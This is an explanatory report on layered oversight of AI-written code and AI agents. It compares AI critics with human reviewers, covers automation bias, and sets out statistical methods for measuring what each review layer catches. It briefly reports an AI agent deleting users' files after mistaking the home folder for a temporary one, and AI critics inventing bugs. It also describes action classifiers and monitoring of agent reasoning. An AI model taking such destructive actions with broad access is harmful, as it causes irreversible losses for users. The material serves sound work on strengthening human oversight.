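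Even if only 35 percent of the AI's extra findings and all of the human ones were worth raising, the AI would add more than the human reviewers. Experts in CodeReviewBench judged that 61 percent of AI reviewers' comments identified a real issue. If the same share of all the AI's findings here were real, including every one that matched a human finding, about 220 of its extra findings would be real, compared with the 156 findings that only people made. But some of the pull requests had no substantive human comments, so everything the AI found in them counted as something people had missed, and the AI would add less on a team with more careful reviewers.

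Bansal attributes about half of the AI's misses to matters such as style and typos, which the prompt told it to skip. The rest included suggestions for restructuring the code and problems that required domain knowledge. These better reflect what a team would lose without human review, since a linter or a different prompt could catch many of the others.

The best independent check of AI-only findings comes from scientific peer review rather than software. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI agents. For 26 percent of the AI criticisms, no human reviewer had made a similar point. The scientists judged 82 percent of those correct, and 48 percent correct, significant and well supported.

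The study also compares human reviewers with each other, which the work on instruction files did not do. On average, one AI reviewer made 27 percent of the points that a given human reviewer had made, and another human reviewer made 26 percent. A human reviewer would therefore add about as many new points after an AI review as after another human's review. When a human reviewer finds something that an AI missed, this alone doesn't show that the AI lacks some human ability, because a second human would probably have missed it too.

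Several AI reviewers were a poorer substitute for several people, because their criticisms overlapped much more than those of human reviewers. Together, the three AI reviewers made 46 percent of the points that human reviewers raised. They did better on the points that the scientists rated most highly, but still missed 41 percent of them. Part of the shortfall arose because each AI review was limited to five criticisms, while human reviewers averaged almost nine. The scientists also noted that the AI reviewers didn't know the accepted methods of some specialised fields and lost track of details in long papers.

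However, for 83 percent of the points human reviewers raised, at least one of the three AI reviewers criticised the same part of the paper, even if it raised a different objection. Coding agents in CRBugBench likewise commented on the right file much more often than they described the bug correctly. An AI comment with the wrong diagnosis may therefore still help a person find the defect, if the person examines the code instead of only checking whether the comment is right.

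## How does human review change when a machine has reviewed first?

Reviewers who start from a machine's comments tend to concentrate on the lines it flagged and find fewer defects on their own elsewhere. The comments can also help reviewers, who usually accept a real defect once it is pointed out.

Reviewers may rely on a machine's verdict instead of checking the work themselves, which psychologists call automation bias, or stay close to the first answer they see, which they call anchoring. For example, a reviewer might approve a pull request because the AI reviewer reported no problems, or might check every flagged line and skim the rest. A heavier workload can have a similar effect without any bias, since a reviewer who gets twice as many pull requests has half as long for each.

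### A better critic and a worse result

In the invented batch of 100 defects, the rules and the critic catch 68, and the human reviewer catches 13 of the other 32. Suppose the company switches to a critic that catches everything the old one did and six more.

| | Machines catch | Left for the reviewer | Share of those the reviewer catches | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old critic | 68 | 32 | 41% | 81 |
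| New critic, same share | 74 | 26 | 41% | 85 |
| New critic, reviewer searches less | 74 | 26 | 20% | 79 |

In the last row, the new critic is better than the old one, but more defects escape. If the machines catch a share M of the defects and the reviewer catches a share h of the rest, the share that escapes is (1 − M)(1 − h). The new critic helps only if this product falls below the old 0.19. Here the product is 0.26 × (1 − h), so the reviewer must catch more than 27 percent of the defects the machines miss.

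The reviewer's share can fall to 27 percent even if they work as carefully as before. The new critic's six extra finds could all be among the 13 defects the reviewer found earlier. The reviewer would then find the other seven of the 26 defects left, or 27 percent, and the total caught would stay at 81. If the share falls below 27 percent, the reviewer is missing defects they used to catch.

### What CriticGPT added to human review

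In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise code written by ChatGPT, and tested how people work with it. They wanted to help the contractors whose ratings OpenAI used to train its models.

CriticGPT was tested on two kinds of bug. Inserted bugs were subtle mistakes that contractors added to ChatGPT's answers, describing each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors were asked to choose mistakes that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. Natural bugs were mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier rater had noticed. People had an advantage on the natural bugs, because a person had already caught every one, while CriticGPT had one advantage on the inserted bugs, because it had trained mostly on bugs of that kind.

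The contractors who reviewed the code had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On the natural bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred the model's to the contractor's 63 percent of the time. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because they didn't know some of the Python libraries involved.

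In the combined condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone. Compared with CriticGPT's reviews, their reviews were no more complete but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints.

CriticGPT also helped people notice problems in answers that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem in such an answer, second raters who saw the criticism marked the answer down substantially 24 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for second raters who saw no criticism. The figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and those were probably worse to begin with.

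CriticGPT reviewed only short pieces of code, without the repository access that later AI reviewers have. Its comments also went to a person, whereas GitHub's Copilot agent revises its code in response to its critic's comments before a person sees it. A person who reviews the revised code has fewer wrong comments to reject but more reason to assume that nothing is left to find.

### Where reviewers look

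*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how AI comments change a reviewer's search. Twenty-nine developers wrote 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had seeded issues, including logic bugs, duplicated code and misleading documentation. A third of the reviews started with no comments, a third with comments from GPT-4, and a third with comments that described every seeded issue. The researchers wrote the last set themselves but told the developers that it was automated.

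| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every seeded issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's comments covered 42 percent of the seeded issues on average, and the developers who started from them added few of the rest. If they had found half of what GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 71 percent. This shortfall doesn't prove that they searched less, because GPT-4 may have found mostly the issues that developers find anyway. But their comments also covered fewer parts of the code than those of developers working without AI. On one program, three such developers raised a total of eight issues in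 places that only one of them mentioned, while three who started from GPT-4's comments raised three.

Two reviewers who start from the same AI comments are therefore likely to miss more of the same defects, even if they work separately.

The third condition shows how a critic can raise a person's catch rate. Developers kept essentially all of the correct comments, so they reported nearly every seeded issue. They also kept 89 percent of the issues that GPT-4 raised, many of which mattered less. Two outside developers rated the severity of GPT-4's additional issues at an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the seeded issues.

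The AI comments didn't save time, though the differences in time were too variable to show that they added any. Randomised trials at Meta give firmer evidence of a slowdown. According to *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviewers spent 5.5 percent longer looking at a change when the page showed AI-written patches responding to their comments, because they felt obliged to check the patches too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers had to click to see them. The trials didn't measure how many defects reviewers found.

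Tufano and colleagues had only 24 reviews in each condition, and GPT-4 is much weaker than the critics of late 2026. A critic that finds most of the defects could raise the total found even if people add nothing. The attention effect may not depend on AI, though. Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which reviewers were more likely to find bugs in the files they saw first. But in another, seeing existing comments helped reviewers find certain kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked.

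Labelling code as AI-generated can also change how long reviewers look at it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled code for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more detailed reading. The researchers didn't measure how many defects the practitioners found. The participants had only four short files to review, so the result may not hold for reviewers with a long queue.

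Reviewers may not notice that a machine has influenced them. The AI conference AAAI gave its reviewers AI-written reviews in a pilot for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 13.8 percent of survey respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 55.6 percent said it hadn't. The AI could have had little influence, or people could have been unaware of its influence. A comparison with reviewers who never saw the AI's review would help to show which explanation is right.

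### When people and AI do better together

Studies of other tasks also find that AI helps people but the combination often falls short. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive g means the combination did better.

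| Combination compared with | Tasks included | g |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | All | 0.64 |
| The better of people or AI | All | −0.23 |
| The better of people or AI | Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The better of people or AI | Creating something | 0.19 |
| The better of people or AI | People better than the AI | 0.46 |
| The better of people or AI | AI better than people | −0.54 |

The result for creative tasks is reliably better than the result for choosing between options, though it isn't reliably different from zero. The largest difference is between tasks that people do better than the AI and tasks that the AI does better. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent. When identifying birds, people were 81 percent accurate, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent.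 Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update to their work covering generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments had also tested the AI by itself.

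These averages don't transfer directly to finding defects. In most of the 2024 experiments, a person made one final decision after seeing the AI's answer, so a bad decision could discard a good answer. A review can keep both the person's and the AI's findings. If nobody throws out a correct comment, a person and an AI critic together will catch at least as many defects as the critic alone. A fairer test would compare what they catch together with the pooled findings of a person and a critic reviewing separately.

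### What happens as volume grows

Many AI-written pull requests get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had only AI reviews, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

In projects with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29 percent of the AI-written ones and 35 percent of the human-written ones had no review. People took part in reviewing about 30 percent of the AI-written ones and 31 percent of the human-written ones. But 26 percent of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2 percent on human-written ones. A human comment is therefore weak evidence that the person examined the code.

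*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that human review of agent-written pull requests became more common. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from more than 50 percent in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. But in 40 percent of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked the agent to write it. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that person counts as a reviewer.

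*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on rising volume. It covers 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

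The share of pull requests in which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The number with a human comment still rose, because the total grew faster. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with a human comment went from about 39 to 65. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful review, so most of the extra code didn't get it.

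He and colleagues found no rise in the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, or in quick follow-up fixes. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures miss unnoticed defects and code that is hard to maintain. The study also can't separate the effects of volume and AI review. Reviewers may have written fewer comments because they were busy, because they trusted the AI or because it had already raised the same points. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

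*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. When asked about reviews that were less thorough than they had wanted, 47 percent said these had become more common since AI-assisted coding began, and 19 percent said they had become less common. Yet 78 percent of those asked said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. People who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up, perhaps because people with the longest review queues are the most likely to adopt AI.

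Other evidence suggests that people don't always give AI-written code less attention. Zhong and colleagues found that human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on human-written code. None of these studies measured what share of defects reviewers caught. The best evidence that volume lowers that share is still the older IBM study, in which inspectors who read faster found fewer defects.

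### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code before they see the machine's comments. This order should prevent anchoring, but they didn't test it. It also means people spend time on defects that a machine could have removed. In the invented batch, they report 45 defects instead of 13.

Developers may also dislike having to review code before they see the AI's review. At the Swedish company WirelessCar, developers tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on demand. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that they generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A team could therefore use the human-first order only for changes where a missed defect would do serious harm.

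Showing evidence with each finding should make wrong comments easier to reject. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference, while in the 2026 update people gained more from AI that gave explanations. The later result is exploratory, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. An explanation is also weaker evidence than a failing test, because a model can convincingly explain a bug that doesn't exist. But even good evidence about the flagged lines doesn't encourage reviewers to read the rest.

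Planting known defects might keep reviewers alert when the critic reports no problems, because they would know that some changes contain a planted defect. None of the studies above tested this. The defects would have to be ones that the critic misses, or its comments would give them away. OpenAI's contractors showed that people can write bugs that roughly meet that standard. Someone also has to make sure that the planted defects never reach customers.

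Limiting volume has better support, though mostly indirect. Reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey typically spent 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At the IBM study's threshold of 125 lines an hour, a reviewer could read 1,250 lines in 10 hours. AI-written pull requests at He and colleagues' company had a median of 66 changed lines, so one person could carefully read about 19 of that size each week, or fewer if they were larger.

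A team with too much code to review can require contributors to do more before they request a review. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests. Respondents were more willing to review a change that was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond passing automated tests, and had a person who would answer questions and maintain the code afterward. They also proposed limits on the review queue. The survey recorded stated preferences and didn't test whether such rules help reviewers find more defects.

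A team can also give the human reviewer a different task from the critic. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work, although this result is exploratory too. It fits the Bosch experiment on giving readers different tasks. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71 percent of reviewers said they had already shifted towards questions of design and intent. The online shop could ask its reviewer whether the company needs a second export module, and leave the search for unsafe queries to CodeQL and the critic.

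## How can a team measure what each layer adds in its own pipeline?

A pipeline's ordinary records don't show how much each layer adds. When layers run in sequence, later ones check only what earlier ones let through, and the records omit defects that every layer misses. A team therefore has to collect additional evidence, usually on a sample of its work.

### What a log of findings leaves out

In the invented batch of 100, the online shop's log would show 40 defects caught by the rules, 28 by the critic and 13 by the human reviewer. Yet removing any one of them would let through only 12 or 13 more defects. The logged count matches that increase only for the human reviewer, the last layer.

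The log doesn't give catch rates either. The reviewer caught 13 of the 32 defects that the machines missed, but nobody at the shop knows there were 32. Medical screening has the same problem when people get a second test only if the first finds nothing. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) points out that the second test's measured accuracy then depends on the first test, and may differ from what it would be if everyone took both.

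Comparing changes that went through different checks can mislead too. Meta's RADAR system automatically reviews and merges low-risk code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that these changes were later undone a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so they would probably have caused less trouble no matter who reviewed them.

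### Running every layer on the same sample

The most direct method is blind parallel review. The team picks changes at random and saves each one as the agent first wrote it. Every layer reviews the saved version without seeing the others' results. Someone then merges duplicate reports and hides which layer made each one, and an engineer confirms which defects are real. The result is a table like the one for the invented batch, but without the row for defects that no layer found.

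If two layers describe the same defect differently and the team doesn't merge the two reports, it will underestimate the overlap between the layers and overestimate what each one adds.

The engineer should also check whether a layer flagged the work for the right reason. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 models review 114 faulty hardware designs and a correct version of each. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74 percent of the faulty designs but explained the actual fault in only 41 percent.

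A team can test the person or tool that confirms reports by mixing in false ones. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, did this with an automated scorer, which rejected all 12 invented claims and kept 11 of 12 real ones. Kwon had replaced an earlier round of hand scoring after finding that it had counted claims in empty answers.

Blind review makes every layer's catch rate look too high, because the team can divide only by the number of defects found. In the invented batch, the human reviewer would seem to catch 45 of 81 defects, or 56 percent, when the true rate is 45 percent. The error inflates every layer's rate by the same factor, so comparisons between layers still hold. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* makes the same point about medical tests when nobody follows up the people who test negative on both. It also suggests choosing between two tests by the number of extra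 false alarms for each extra case found.

Comparing layers' results can't show how many failures all of them missed, however many layers there are. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), nine sets of human and AI decisions covered the same research papers. Of the 316 papers that proved relevant, seven were found by only one human workflow and no other. But nobody had checked the papers that all the original workflows rejected, so the study couldn't count the relevant papers among them.

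To fill in some of that row, the team can ask an expert to spend much longer on a random sample of the changes that every layer passed. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* recommends the equivalent for medical tests, and warns that the sample must be large enough to include a useful number of missed cases. If 5 percent of the passed changes contain a defect, the expert would need to examine about 100 to find five.

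Blind review also measures what reviewers find without seeing the critic's comments. If they normally see those comments first, they may search differently without them, so blind review can't measure what they add in everyday use.

### Seeding known defects

Seeding known defects gives the team a complete list of defects, which a log or a blind review can't provide. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) describes a large collection of AI reviews of AI-written code. Nobody knew where the defects in that code were, so the collection couldn't be used to determine whether author and reviewer shared blind spots. The paper proposes injecting known defects to solve this.

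The team seeds realistic changes with defects, sends them through the normal pipeline and records which layers flag the defects. It should keep running the later layers after an earlier one has caught a defect, or the results, like the log, won't show whether the later layers would have caught it too. In 1972 the software engineer Harlan Mills proposed that seeding could also estimate the number of real defects. If testers find 16 of 20 seeded defects and 40 real ones, they have apparently found 80 percent of each, so there were about 50 real defects and about 10 remain.

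That calculation works only if seeded defects are as hard to find as real ones, and they are usually easier. Mahmud compared the two kinds in the same 42 hardware designs. The 12 models tested missed 28 of 504 real AI-written bugs but only 9 of 504 bugs made by changing one operator or value, so the seeded bugs understated the miss rate by a factor of three. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), AI code reviewers' F1 scores were 92 percent lower on real bugs alone. The artificial bugs in that study were short and familiar, and each code change contained only one.

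How realistically people or models write the defects also matters. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rated bugs injected into machine-learning code from 1 to 5 for realism. Those rated 1 looked like open sabotage with made-up comments to justify it, while those rated 4 or 5 looked like honest mistakes. The safest source is defects from the team's own past work. In an inspection experiment at NASA, for example, researchers took two of the documents and put back defects that engineers had found in later stages of the original project.

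The number of seeded defects can change how carefully people look. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this with breast X-rays in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 images with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 to 1 percent. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 images in one session, where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12 percent of the cancers.

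Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the later session. The settings differed in other ways, since the radiologists knew the session was a test. Still, a team that gives reviewers a folder full of broken changes will probably overestimate how much they catch on an ordinary day.

As a safeguard, Evans and her colleagues also had the system reveal that an inserted image was a test if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it. A code-hosting system could likewise reveal that a change was seeded when a reviewer objects to it, and block every seeded change from merging even if nobody objects.

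### Holding a layer back at random

A team can measure what a layer adds under real working conditions by running a randomised trial. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* describes how medical researchers use such trials to compare a new screening test with the standard one. For code, the team can randomly assign each change to get the critic's review either at the usual time or later.

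Delaying the critic is safer than removing it. On half of the changes, the reviewer sees the critic's comments first, as usual. On the other half, the comments stay hidden until the reviewer has finished, and then appear before anyone merges the change. If both groups resembled the invented batch, the critic would add 28 defects in the usual order and the reviewer would report 13. With the delay, the reviewer would report 29 and the critic would then add 12.

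If seeing the comments first doesn't affect the reviewers, both groups should end with about the same total, 81 here. A higher total in the delayed group would suggest that early comments make reviewers search less. The team can make this comparison without knowing how many defects exist, because the random draw makes the groups similar on average.

To measure what a layer adds, a team has to choose at random which work goes through it, because people who volunteer for a new tool may also write better code. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports how many developers adopted an AI-assisted tool for reviewing their own changes, but doesn't claim to measure the tool's effect, because developers chose whether to try it.

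A short trial is biased because reviewers don't have time to develop the habits they would have if the critic were removed permanently. Some may relax because they know the critic will check the change later, and others may search harder when they see no comments.

To learn how many defects escape without a layer, the team has to remove it completely for one group of changes, and this trial needs far more changes. Suppose 5 percent of changes cause a problem after merging when the critic runs and 7 percent when it doesn't. The team would need about 2,200 changes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. It should limit the trial to changes where a mistake would be easy to undo.

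### Tracing escaped defects

When a defect turns up after release, the team can find the change that introduced it, list the layers that passed it and work out why each one did. It can then run newer versions of the layers on the original change.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of test, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. In March 2026 the company changed its coding tool, Claude Code, to discard the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug made the tool discard it on every later turn as well, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

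Anthropic then ran its AI reviewer on the changes that had caused the bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used the older Opus 4.6. The company decided to give its reviewer access to more repositories.

Tracing can't rank the existing layers, because they all missed every escaped defect. It is better for finding gaps and judging a possible new layer, but it has three biases. It covers only defects that somebody noticed, which leaves out most maintainability problems. The investigators know where the bug is, so they may give a new reviewer more helpful context than it would normally get. And a reviewer that objects to everything would catch every escaped defect, so the team should also run the new reviewer on a similar number of correct changes and count the false alarms.

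### Estimating what everybody missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two reviews to estimate how many defects both missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many already have marks. If many do, the population is probably small.

Suppose a critic finds 30 real defects and a person working separately finds 24, with 12 in common. The person found 12 of the critic's 30, or 40 percent. If the person also found 40 percent of all the defects, then 24 is 40 percent of the total, and the total is 60. In general,

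estimated total = (defects A finds × defects B finds) ÷ overlap = 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60.

Together they found 30 + 24 − 12, or 42, defects, so they missed an estimated 18. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance makes this estimate imprecise. The 95 percent interval for the total number of defects runs from about 42, which would mean they missed nothing, to about 75. A single pull request rarely has enough defects for a useful estimate, but a team can add up the counts from many, as *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains.

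The method assumes independent misses. If A and B have catch rates a and b, and their misses have covariance Cov, the estimate comes out at roughly

true total × ab ÷ (ab + Cov).

When the layers tend to miss the same defects, Cov is positive and the estimate is too low. The counts in the example would also fit a true total of 80 with a correlation between misses (φ) of only 0.17. In that case, the critic and the person would have missed the same 38 defects, more than twice the estimate.

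Capture-recapture can underestimate how many defects AI reviewers miss. In Song's test, Claude and GPT-5.4 together missed 65 of the 150 seeded defects. One model found 56 defects, the other found 64, and 35 of these were the same, so capture-recapture estimates a total of 102 (56 × 64 ÷ 35), which implies that they missed only 17.

Two human reviewers may not be independent either if both use AI. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that reviews of the same scientific paper increasingly overlap in content, even among reviews that a detector didn't flag as AI-written.

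When reviewers look for different things, the formula overestimates the total instead. In one case in *PRISM* (2026), four human reviewers of a scientific paper raised 14 valid flaws between them, and an AI reviewer raised 14 with almost no overlap. The formula would estimate 98 flaws in total if the two sets shared two, and 196 if they shared one. It is unsuitable when a team gives its critic and its reviewers different tasks.

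Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) tested the method in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, using NASA professionals' reviews of eight requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. They formed every possible team of each size from each document's reviewers and compared six formulas for estimating the total number of defects. Most estimates were too low. No formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and the best one for three inspectors was typically 27 percent too low.

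For four or more inspectors, they recommended the jackknife, a formula that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest version estimates the total number of defects by taking the number of different defects found and adding (k − 1)/k times the number that only one of the k inspectors found. If four inspectors find 40 defects and only one inspector found 16 of them, the estimated total is 40 + ¾ × 16, or 52. If many defects were found by only one inspector, many others were probably missed by everyone. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* reports that most evaluations favour the jackknife, but that the field needed more experience of using it in practice.

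El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors under 48 conditions, using documents with 30 defects. In one set of conditions, each inspector caught 72 percent of the easy defects and 8 percent of the hard ones. The best formula's typical estimate of the total number of defects was exactly right when all of them were easy, 27 percent too low when a third were hard, and 53 percent too low when two-thirds were hard. Decisions about whether to inspect a document again, based on these estimates, were often right less than 70 percent of the time.

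A capture-recapture estimate from two similar layers is therefore best treated as a rough minimum for the number of defects. If it shows many remain, the team has good reason to look again, but a low estimate is weak evidence that the work is clean.

### How many defects a test needs

A layer can catch every defect in a small test and still miss some later. If its miss rate is m, its chance of catching all of n seeded defects is (1 − m)ⁿ. A layer with a 3 percent miss rate therefore has about a 5 percent chance of catching all of 100 defects. A team that sees no misses in 100 can say, with 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below about 3 percent. For n defects, this limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

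| To show that the miss rate is below | Seeded defects needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These must be different defects. Running a critic five times on 20 defects gives 100 results but much less information than running it once on 100 defects. In Kwon's study, two passes of AI review found the planted defect in 22 of 24 attempts, compared with 14 of 24 for one pass. If the attempts had been independent, a difference that large would have had a 1.7 percent probability of occurring by chance. But they came from eight cases with three runs each, and the runs of a case usually agreed. Treating each case as one unit raised the probability to 6.25 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold. Kwon concluded that the study needed more cases rather than more runs.

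The confidence limit also applies only to defects like the seeded ones. If real defects are three times as likely to get through, as in Mahmud's comparison, the miss rate on real defects could still be as high as 9 percent when the limit on seeded ones is 3 percent.

### Putting an interval on what a layer adds

For a complete list of n defects, a layer's marginal catch rate is a simple proportion p, and an approximate 95 percent interval is

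p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

In the invented batch, the human reviewer adds 13 of 100 defects when last, so the interval is 13 ± 6.6 percent, or about 6 to 20 percent. The rules and the critic each add 12 when last. A sample this size therefore can't show which of the three layers could be dropped with the fewest extra defects missed. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many defects. For small counts, the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which Mahmud used, is safer, and here it gives about 7 to 21 percent.

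If the list contains only defects that the layers found, the team doesn't know n, the total number of defects. It can instead report how many extra defects each layer catches per hundred changes.

Defects in the same pull request often resemble each other, which makes the simple interval too narrow. Resampling whole pull requests fixes this. If the sample has 30 pull requests, the team draws 30 from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the marginal catch rate. It does this several thousand times and takes the range that covers the middle 95 percent of the results. Song resampled this way and got an interval of 6.7 to 22.0 percentage points for the 14-point gain from pairing Claude with GPT-5.4 instead of using Claude twice.

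To compare two layers on the same defects, the team should count only the defects that one layer caught and the other missed. In the capture-recapture example, the critic alone found 18 and the person alone found 12. If the two were equally good, each of these 30 defects would be equally likely to have been caught by either one, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 36 percent of the time. The critic's overall lead of 30 to 24 is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

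### Weighting defects by harm

To account for how much harm each defect would do, the team gives it a weight, such as the hours that would be lost if it escaped. A layer's weighted marginal catch rate is the total weight of the defects that only it finds, divided by the total weight of all defects. Someone who doesn't know which layer found each defect should set the weights, because people may be tempted to rate a favourite tool's findings as more serious.

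Weights can make the result depend on very few defects. Suppose the reviewer's 13 unique finds include one security hole weighted at 200 hours and 12 small problems weighted at one hour each, while the critic's 12 are weighted at five hours each. The reviewer adds 212 hours and the critic 60. Without the security hole, the reviewer would add only 12. If the team resampled the 100 defects, about 37 percent of the new batches would omit the security hole, so the interval would be extremely wide. In such cases, reporting serious and minor defects separately and seeding more serious ones is more informative.

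### When to measure again

A layer's catch rate depends on the mix of defects, so it can change when a new model writes the code. Suppose a test suite catches 80 percent of defects in how the program behaves and none of those that only make the code hard to maintain. If behavioural defects fall from 70 to 30 percent of the total, the suite's overall catch rate falls from 56 to 24 percent. The METR maintainers saw the mix shift in this direction with newer models.

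The team needs a fresh sample of work whenever it changes the model that writes the code, because the old sample contains the old model's mistakes. Seeded defects copied from past bugs have the same limitation. When only the critic changes, the team can run the new critic on the saved sample, as Anthropic did with its two Opus models.

Changes to a model's instructions can also affect quality. Anthropic added a line telling Claude Code to keep its answers short after several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. It later removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3 percent drop, and the company withdrew the instruction. It now tests every instruction change separately on each model.

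## How should an oversight pipeline for AI agents be put together?

A pipeline should run quick automatic checks first, let only the most reliable ones block work, and save human review for changes where it prevents enough harm to justify the reviewers' time. Actions that could do lasting damage need a check before they run, because a later review can't undo the damage.

### Work that can wait and actions that can't

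A pull request does nothing until someone merges it, so a team can hold it for a day, run several checks and send it back for repair. But when an agent deletes a folder or sends an email, the effect is immediate, and reviewing the finished code afterwards is too late to prevent it. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. The company said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), that this happened most often when users had given the agent full access, with no automatic reviewer and no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files an agent can change and which sites it can reach). The model had mistaken the user's home folder for a temporary one.

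The check an action needs depends mainly on how easily someone could undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent that can read and search files without review, because reading and searching change nothing. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because version control keeps the old copies. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one.

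Most teams need to check both an agent's actions and its finished work. An action reviewer may approve every step towards a program that gives wrong results, and a code reviewer won't see that the agent copied a password while writing the program. OpenAI treats automated code review as one of several complementary checks, alongside monitoring an agent's actions and reasoning.

### When a layer is worth its cost

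A layer is worth adding if the harm it prevents exceeds what it costs to run, including its false alarms:

D × c × H > N × r + F

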